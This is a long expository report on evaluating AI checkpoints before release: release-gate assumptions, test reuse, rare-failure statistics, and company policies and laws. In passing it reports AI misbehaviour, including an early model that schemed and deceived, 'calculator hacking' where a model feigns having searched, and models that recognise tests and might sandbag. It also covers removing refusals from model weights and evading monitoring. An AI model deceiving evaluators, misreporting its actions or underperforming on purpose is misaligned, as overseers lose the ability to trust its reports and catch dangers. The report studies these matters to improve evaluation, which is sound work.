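Testing a checkpoint by adding noise to its weights takes less compute than fine-tuning it, because it involves no training. Springer and colleagues scaled the noise in each layer to the size that layer's weights had before training, so every checkpoint received the same amount. The test can help a developer decide which checkpoints to examine, but it cannot replace the fine-tuning test because random noise moves the weights in a different direction from fine-tuning. The developer should also compress each checkpoint to the precision planned for the finished model.

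If outsiders will be able to fine-tune the model, the developer should fine-tune it on an unrelated subject after post-training, then repeat the tests of what post-training taught. Feng and colleagues found that models with nearly identical results after post-training could differ clearly after this further fine-tuning. These studies of fragility mostly did not cover reinforcement learning.

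## Whether passing the tests justifies release

Developers can use the tests described so far as a release gate, a rule that lets them release a model only if it achieves stated results. The reasoning seems simple: the model passed, so it is safe enough to release. But *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that safety arguments built on tests depend on many assumptions, and argues that developers should state and justify them. A release gate needs at least six:

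1. The test still measures what it measured when it was new.
2. A model that seldom fails in testing will seldom fail in use.
3. The checkpoint in the test behaves like the system that users will get.
4. The tests brought out everything the model can do.
5. The tests cover the tasks on which a failure would do serious harm.
6. The model cannot do harm before its release.

If all six are true, a model that passes is probably safe enough to release. Each faces a serious objection, but developers can address most of these objections.

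### Reusing a test

A held-out test becomes less independent each time a developer uses it to choose among checkpoints. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good checkpoints, and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest score will be 2.8 points above the checkpoints' true score. With five checkpoints it will be 1.7 points above, and with 100 it will be 3.8. If the pass mark is 2 points above the true score, there is an 85 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will pass.

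*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* measured this effect in 75 fine-tuning runs by choosing the best checkpoint on one half of the test questions and testing it on the other half. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the first half but by only 0.05 points on the second, so almost all of the gain was luck.

A developer who keeps changing a model until it passes has a similar problem. If an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the developer tries ten versions that are no safer, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass.

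Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this, because the scores reveal something about the answers. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the problem in machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on hidden data. Suppose the hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A competitor submits 1,000 sets of random answers, reverses every set that scored below half, and takes the majority answer to each question. These majority answers will score about 79 per cent on the test and 50 per cent on new questions.

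Ordinary developers don't behave like this competitor, and reusing tests seems to have done less damage than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of severe damage from reuse. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) deliberately broke the rule against using test questions to choose training settings, in an experiment with 36,000 models trained on small image and language tasks. The scores rose, but often by less than they varied for other reasons, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

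A stable ranking is less reassuring when a model must reach a fixed threshold to be released. If reuse raises every score by 2 points, the best model still comes first, but a model that should have missed the threshold by 1 point now passes.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation for why ordinary reuse of a test has only a mild effect. The researchers had AI agents develop models with repeated feedback from a test, then gave a fresh agent a summary of each recipe in at most 32 tokens. The fresh agent largely matched the original results. A summary that short can't contain much about the quirks of particular test questions. But when the researchers gave the agents the test data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 checkpoints did over 10 per cent better on that test than on held-out data.

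The safest remedy is a fresh test that the developer uses only once, on the final candidate. If the model fails and the developer changes it in response, the next attempt needs another fresh test. This soon becomes expensive, so some designs allow reuse but reveal less each time. In the one that Bertran and colleagues tested, the agent learned only whether a new model had beaten the best one so far. The margin of error is then:

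margin = √(ln(2 × H / r) / (2 × n))

Here n is the number of test questions, r is the accepted risk that the margin is too small, and H is the number of feedback histories that could have led to this point. With 5,000 questions, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. The margin depends on the logarithm of H, so it only roughly doubles as H rises from 1 to about 14 million. The agents did at least as well with this feedback as with full scores. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems that revise themselves, revealing only each decision and dividing the acceptable risk of error among all possible histories.

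Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that such designs protect less well when a test reports several scores. Few submissions set a new record on a single score, but with ten scores a model can be the best in many different ways, and each new record reveals something about the hidden questions. They attacked four benchmarks with thousands of submissions. The attacker's final submission came first without deserving to in 49 per cent of trials when the benchmarks revealed only records in the overall score, and in 95 per cent when they revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks.

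Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development. Still, a release gate often combines separate tests of knowledge, refusals and memorisation. A developer could tell the training team only whether the model passed overall, but the team would then learn little about what to fix.

### When no failures appear

A model can pass every trial and still fail often once millions of people use it. If it fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. After 300 clean trials, a developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For n clean trials:

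highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

If one trial fails, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use.

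Tests that check only one answer per question can easily miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave a harmful answer to 0.3 per cent of the requests. Across 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9 per cent of the requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 1.6 to 74.0 per cent.

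Some of those failures may be mistakes by the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the requests. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, but anyone looking for very rare failures needs a judge that makes mistakes less often than those failures occur.

Testers can estimate low rates with fewer samples by making failures more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then gave each harmful answer from the altered model a weight and each harmless one a zero:

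weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The average over all the answers estimates the original model's failure rate. If 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to give each harmful answer, the estimate is 100 / 500 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary testing.

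In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used altered weights to estimate the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. They worked with two small models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and with events whose true probability they could establish separately. For the rarest events in the smaller model, 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average. Estimates with an error this large are still accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million.

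Importance sampling is reliable only if the altered model fails in all the ways that matter. If the original model has two equally likely ways to fail and the altered model almost never shows one of them, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and concentrate on unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. Their method depends on recognising such answers early.

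These estimates apply to particular requests, and users will send requests that nobody has tested. Harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of answering harmfully when given one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19 per cent chance when given the worst of 25 rewordings.

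Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in a small test to those in a larger set. If p is the chance of failure on the worst of n requests, their method assumes that:

−ln p = A / n^α

This has the same form as the formula Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores. Suppose the worst of 100 requests causes a failure 0.01 per cent of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 0.1 per cent of the time. The formula predicts 0.56 per cent for the worst of 10,000 and 2.1 per cent for the worst of 100,000.

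Jones and colleagues fitted the formula to the ten riskiest requests in tests of 100 to 1,000 requests. Their forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. But they drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and forecasting the risk for a billion real requests from 1,000 test requests would require a factor of a million.

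With these methods, a developer can estimate the rate of a known kind of failure even when it is too rare for direct testing to detect, but not the rate of a failure that nobody has defined.

### From the checkpoint to the product

A checkpoint from pretraining will change a great deal before users see it. Post-training may add abilities, to an extent that depends on how much room the checkpoint has to improve. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, notes that developers may learn little from running a benchmark on an early model before fine-tuning. Tools and other software can add abilities even after release.

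A longer running time also gives the model more chances to fail. If an AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a harmful action at each step, it has a 2 per cent chance of taking at least one in a 200-step task. In a ten-step test, the chance is only 0.1 per cent.

One response is to require a safety buffer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes buffers measured in computing power or months. A model passes only if its results suggest it is at least that far from a dangerous ability. This allows for some progress between tests, but the buffer can be too small if an ability appears suddenly.

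*Safety Cases* (2024) considers evidence of inability strong when a model falls far short of the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe. GPT-2, for example, is unlikely to cause one. Developers have to show a large margin because it is difficult to rule out that software added after release will make a system dangerous. According to the paper, this kind of argument will probably work less well for more capable models. A system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the abilities being tested for, so its developer would need a different argument for releasing it.

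A developer can also test the finished system in conditions close to real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next reply. It uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and it can later check the forecast.

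Williams and colleagues forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Across several releases, when a misbehaviour's real rate changed by at least half, their method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as the one before it. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

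Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The test used the same model that OpenAI released, so testing the right model can still give the wrong answer if the surrounding software differs.

Agents that use tools are harder to test realistically. Letting an unreleased model change real files or send real messages could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' replies. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of earlier tool use, a model asked to pick out the real session was right only about half the time. A convincing reply may still differ from what the real tool would have returned, and that difference may change the agent's next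 action.

### Abilities that the tests don't bring out

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean the model lacks the ability, or that the tester failed to bring it out. The model may have refused, misunderstood the format or stopped too early. METR's *Notes* reported in November 2026 that recent models can often recognise tests, so they might also behave differently in them.

Refusals are particularly misleading because users may find ways around them, and anyone with the weights can remove much of the refusal behaviour directly. When Xu and colleagues prepared Apertus 1.5 for release, they therefore tested each candidate for misuse both as it was and with its refusals removed. They also gave early access to a security company and two Swiss government bodies, which assessed how much the model could help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well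 as its overall risk. The team's head of safety and security then made a recommendation that informed the release decision.

Removing a model's refusals lets testers see abilities it would otherwise refuse to show, but they may still miss others. Removing refusals doesn't teach the model to use unfamiliar tools, for example, and later users will have more time to experiment than any testing team. A developer can estimate how much the testers miss by secretly training a model to hide an ability and asking them to find it. If they can't, their failure to find a similar ability in a real candidate is only weak evidence that the candidate lacks it. The evidence is stronger if they found the planted ability, although an ability that a model acquired by itself may be harder to find than a planted one.

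### Whether the tests cover the danger

Testers usually have to measure something easier or safer than the harm itself. No developer will check whether an amateur can build a biological weapon with a model's help, but, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes, a tester can see whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on part of the process. A person might pass such a test and still lack the practical skill, or the model might give useful help on a step the questions leave out.

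A test may accurately measure the wrong thing. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) argues that a check should separate good outcomes from bad ones before a developer lets it block a release. For example, a program that identifies untidy code perfectly is useless as a gate if untidy code fails for users no more often than tidy code. Tests can also pass unacceptable work. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed SWE-bench Verified.

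The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment that connect test results to harm more explicitly.

| Assessment | What the developer shows | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier model | The new model is no more capable than one already judged safe | It may be better in one narrow, dangerous field |
| Bottleneck test | The model can't help with a step that stops most attackers | Experts may have chosen the wrong step |
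| Threat simulation | People with the model do no better at a realistic imitation of the task | The trial may be too small or too unlike a real attack |

A threat simulation needs the fewest assumptions about which abilities matter, but it is expensive and can easily miss an effect. Suppose 40 people attempt the task without the model and 40 attempt it with the model. If four succeed without it and ten succeed with it, the success rate rises from 10 to 25 per cent. That difference is only 1.8 standard errors, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A developer who treats the result as a pass would ignore a possible 2.5-fold increase in successful attempts.

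Replaying real conversations lets developers test for everyday misbehaviour without having to guess what users will ask. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. That is only one example, however, and the misbehaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a test of one million. Old conversations also contain no examples of uses that only the new model makes possible, which may be the uses a developer most needs to understand.

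### Harm before release

Deciding at release whether a model is safe is too late if it can already do harm inside the company. Developers use new models internally first, often as coding agents with access to company systems. During that period, an agent could delete data or leak secrets, and someone could steal the model's weights. METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside AI companies.

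Developers can answer this objection by also testing models before internal use. Williams and colleagues consider risk assessment essential at that stage too, and tried their simulated tools on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. Before employees give a model access to company systems, a developer could test it with the same permissions and restrict what it can do until it passes. If a checkpoint might be dangerous even in a test with tools, the developer would need to start with tests that give it no access to anything real.

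The earlier the test, the less the checkpoint resembles the finished system, so a developer needs early gates as well as the final one. This is separate from what companies have promised to test before internal use and what the law requires.

### Decisions after a failure and after a pass

A failed test can justify holding back a model even if most of the six premises are false. If a model gives practical help with a cyberattack in a narrow and unrealistic test that developers have reused for years, it has still given that help. This can be reason enough to hold the model back, even if the tester doesn't know how often it would give such help or whether it has other dangerous abilities.

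A passed test gives weaker support because the model may have the ability without having shown it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. Repeated trials can limit how often we should expect a model to fail at a defined task under fixed conditions, but they don't limit what someone could get it to do under different conditions.

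The difference also depends on how often a test is wrong. Suppose one candidate model in ten has a dangerous ability, and the test detects it 70 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other candidates. The probability that a model has the ability rises from 10 to 61 per cent if it fails the test and falls to 3.4 per cent if it passes. If the test detected the ability 99 per cent of the time, a pass would lower the probability to about 0.1 per cent. Passing is therefore evidence that a model lacks the ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the test misses the ability, which developers seldom know.

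After a failure, a developer has good reason to delay release, restrict access, add safeguards and find the cause. Abandoning the model at once would be premature, because a failure can be a false alarm. The Olmo 3 checkpoint that scored zero on arithmetic had a problem with chat markers, and a model that narrowly misses a threshold may have been unlucky. If the developer corrects such a fault, they should use a new test, because repeating the old one until the model passes would bring back the problem of selection.

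Passing the tests supports decisions the developer can reverse, such as starting the next stage of training or giving a small group of users access under close monitoring. It can also support a wide release when the possible harm is limited, or when the model is clearly less capable than others that people already use safely. For a model that might help cause a catastrophe, the developer also needs evidence that the tests would have detected the danger, and a safety margin to allow for later improvements. Publishing the weights requires the strongest evidence, because the developer cannot take them back if a later test reveals something earlier tests missed.

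## What company policies and laws require

The largest AI companies have published policies on when they will test their models for dangerous abilities and how they will respond to the results. Governments have since written parts of these policies into law. The early policies called for new tests after a set amount of progress, so a test could be due in the middle of a training run. Most current rules apply only when a developer releases a model or starts using it internally.

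### Retesting after a fourfold increase

The early policies measured progress in effective compute, which treats a better training method as if it were extra computing power:

effective compute = operations used in training × efficiency of the method compared with an older one

If a developer doubles the computing power and finds a method that reaches the same loss with half as many operations, effective compute rises fourfold.

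Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, required the company to test a model fully if it was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. This could mean an improvement on automated tests equal to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and in ways of bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic counted that progress in months because it had no better way to measure it. If the full tests could not show that the model was well below a danger threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it and add stronger safeguards.

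OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) used the same idea with different numbers. The table shows how long each increase would take if computing power and efficiency each grew threefold a year, making effective compute grow ninefold. The threefold rates are an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Policy | Increase that called for new tests | Time to reach it | Separate time limit |
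|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold | 3.8 months | As often as needed |
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2026 | Fourfold | 7.6 months | Six months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold | 9.8 months | Three months of progress in fine-tuning |

A fourfold increase in training operations can span three quarters of a single run, so a developer could test a model a quarter of the way through and not again until the end.

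Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required a model to be tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It also required a safety buffer. A model passed only if it seemed to be at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous ability, so after the next fourfold increase it should still have been at least 1.5-fold away.

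Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some of its tests left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason before answering. In October 2024 it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because nobody could confidently predict how large it needed to be. These were reasonable grounds for a change, but fixed numbers had let anyone who knew the dates tell that Anthropic had missed its deadline, even by three days.

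### Current company policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all the models it has released every three to six months, rather than when a model passes a compute threshold. The report also covers internal models whose risks from misalignment or from automating research are significantly greater than those of earlier models. These include at least any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

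Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, which could be some time after employees begin using the model. The policy sets no test for a checkpoint that nobody is using yet.

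Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether to release a model, even after a bad evaluation result. The Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report.

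Anthropic promises to delay development only for "highly capable" models, and only in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to double the overall rate of AI progress. Testing one checkpoint cannot show whether the rate has doubled, because Anthropic has to compare progress across several generations of models.

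The earlier policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, think that dropping this promise makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. However, the promise always had an exception in case competitors took fewer precautions. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would have meant costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund came to see the change more positively for these reasons, and because the Risk Reports cover internal models. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and it has to get an outside review only if the trust asks for one or if a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

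Anthropic has recently done more than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also proposes principles for legislation. A pause in releases does not in itself stop training or internal use.

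OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". An internal safety group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the decisions. They may relax the requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

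OpenAI had to apply the higher threshold in August 2026 to Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company announced that after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It published this the day after reaching that conclusion, without waiting for proof that Astra had them.

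The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. The company uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also does this before large-scale internal use. Even this earlier review can come long after pretraining has ended.

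### Laws, the European code and the White House accord

According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies have adopted policies like Anthropic's, and these policies became a basis for laws in the European Union, California and New York. Whether the laws cover a model depends mainly on the number of operations used to train it.

| Rule | Threshold | Before release | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
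| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, run lighter tests during development and carry out a full risk assessment | Send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 10^26 operations | Publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Publish a report on the model |

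The European rules cover training most directly. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs it must run lighter tests at points it chooses itself, based on training compute, time or stage of development. It may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it considers the risks acceptable. The company also decides what counts as acceptable, although the AI Office can question its choices.

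California law does not set a test result that models must achieve. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish their own frameworks and follow them, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, though they can propose another reasonable schedule. These summaries could reveal a danger before a model is released, but only if employees are already using it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

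Companies have written separate documents to meet these duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The compute thresholds leave out most of the models that researchers can study closely. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each training token. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, this gives:

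6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

The largest fully open model from the Swiss project therefore falls below even the European threshold.

Training compute has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, text written by other models and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Much of the compute these methods use may not count towards a legal threshold. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws assumed AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, at a time when companies were turning to other methods.

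In the United States, the companies have also made voluntary commitments to the federal government by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who would presumably apply them. Those standards will largely determine whether the audits cover models still in training.

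### Memorisation and lost reliability

The company policies concern catastrophic harm. Anthropic's four thresholds cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A model could reproduce whole novels, or fail a tenth of the questions it answered correctly at an earlier checkpoint, without approaching any of these thresholds. The Californian law has a similar focus, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

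The European code addresses memorisation in its copyright chapter. Companies that sign it must take proportionate technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected training text in ways that infringe copyright. This rule concerns outputs, so a company could comply just by filtering a model's answers. It does not require the company to plant test passages or check earlier checkpoints. It would also do little to protect private information that nobody holds copyright in, which data protection law covers instead.

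Reliability is a smaller part of these policies and laws. The code's safety chapter lists unreliable performance among the tendencies that companies should consider when looking for large-scale risks. The AI Act also has accuracy requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but they apply to the finished system. None of these rules requires a developer to compare two checkpoints question by question.

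### What companies disclose about unfinished models

Companies usually publish their test results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Some cards include results from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, describes tests of six versions for dangerous abilities. The six included an early version with minimal fine-tuning, two that would help with almost any request, and the final model. All of them had been through some post-training, so none was a pretraining checkpoint.

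The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes problems that such tests revealed. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic also found that early versions followed harmful instructions too readily, partly because it had accidentally left out a set of fine-tuning examples. It corrected this before release, so the final results alone would not have shown that testing had changed the model.

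Anthropic (2026) notes that its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 described how hard it had become to rule out that a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The assessments had become more subjective than the company would have liked. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the review that a model goes through before internal use and the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. It analyses Mythos 5 and a system identified only as "Model 2". It lists among its limitations the possibility that abilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale, which is a good reason to test models during a training run.

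In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures of what happens inside AI companies: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with about as much access as its own risk teams. These evaluators could check much more than a system card reveals, including what happens during training.

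### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that companies could use pretraining loss as a shared measure of general intelligence. He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression of text. The measure would work even if AI did most of the development, because it depends only on how well the resulting model predicts text.

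The proposal would set a series of limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would agree not to go below the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki gives the example of a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring and other current methods of checking behaviour to become less dependable, and models to get better at detecting tests.

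A limit could matter soon, because Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and one of OpenAI's models has already reached about 0.76. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026, the loss would fall to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the earlier pace, it would take almost three years to reach 0.70.

Pachocki admits four difficulties:

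- Companies cannot easily compare their losses.
- A given loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability.
- Loss does not reflect progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) gives an example of why loss is hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If they use 20 per cent more, an Anthropic model that predicts a text exactly as well as an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.76 would have a loss of 0.63, which is below the range that worries Pachocki. Measuring bits per byte on a shared set of text would solve this. Linking loss to abilities is harder, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

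Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shares the aim of keeping AI from improving itself without human oversight, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his reply, lists the examples he gives for the first, which is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's models show larger differences:

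| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also objects that companies could change their loss by adjusting the training or the test format, without making the model less capable. Finally, he argues that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning rewards results and a model may find harmful ways of getting them. How much this matters depends on how far a limit would shift companies' efforts, and they already have strong reasons to invest in reinforcement learning.

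His alternative is to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers a limit should prevent, but harder to turn into one number that every company calculates the same way. A model that recognises tests might deliberately do badly on a test of its ability to evade monitoring, whereas a base model's loss is probably harder for the model to manipulate. Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

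Ivanov roughly estimates that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, because open-weight models at a fixed loss still improved about half as fast as the best ones. The real effect would probably be smaller, since companies would move people and computing power from pretraining to post-training.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports limiting pretraining perplexity, with reservations. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version in which companies train no models with a lower loss than today's for at least the next few months. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. A lasting slowdown would therefore need other restrictions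 as well.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about what happens when a limit ends. While it was in force, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them in large runs. If they then lifted the limit, or one company broke it, progress could quickly catch up with its earlier trend. Someone could also leak or steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods too, but they point out that a delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

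A more practical problem is that a company might game the limit by training its model to predict several tokens at once, changing how it divides text into tokens, or adding data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to reverse. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to reveal any hidden abilities. Some cases would still be unclear, because a company can have good reasons for changing its training objective. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice the most blatant attempts and companies to improve the rules over time.

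Larsen and colleagues consider the other difficulties less serious. They think an outside body could create a shared test set fairly easily, and that AI safety and security are already inadequate enough to justify slowing down, even if no one knows which abilities appear at which loss. They would support a limit on these terms if a reasonable third party enforced it, but Pachocki's proposal does not name one.
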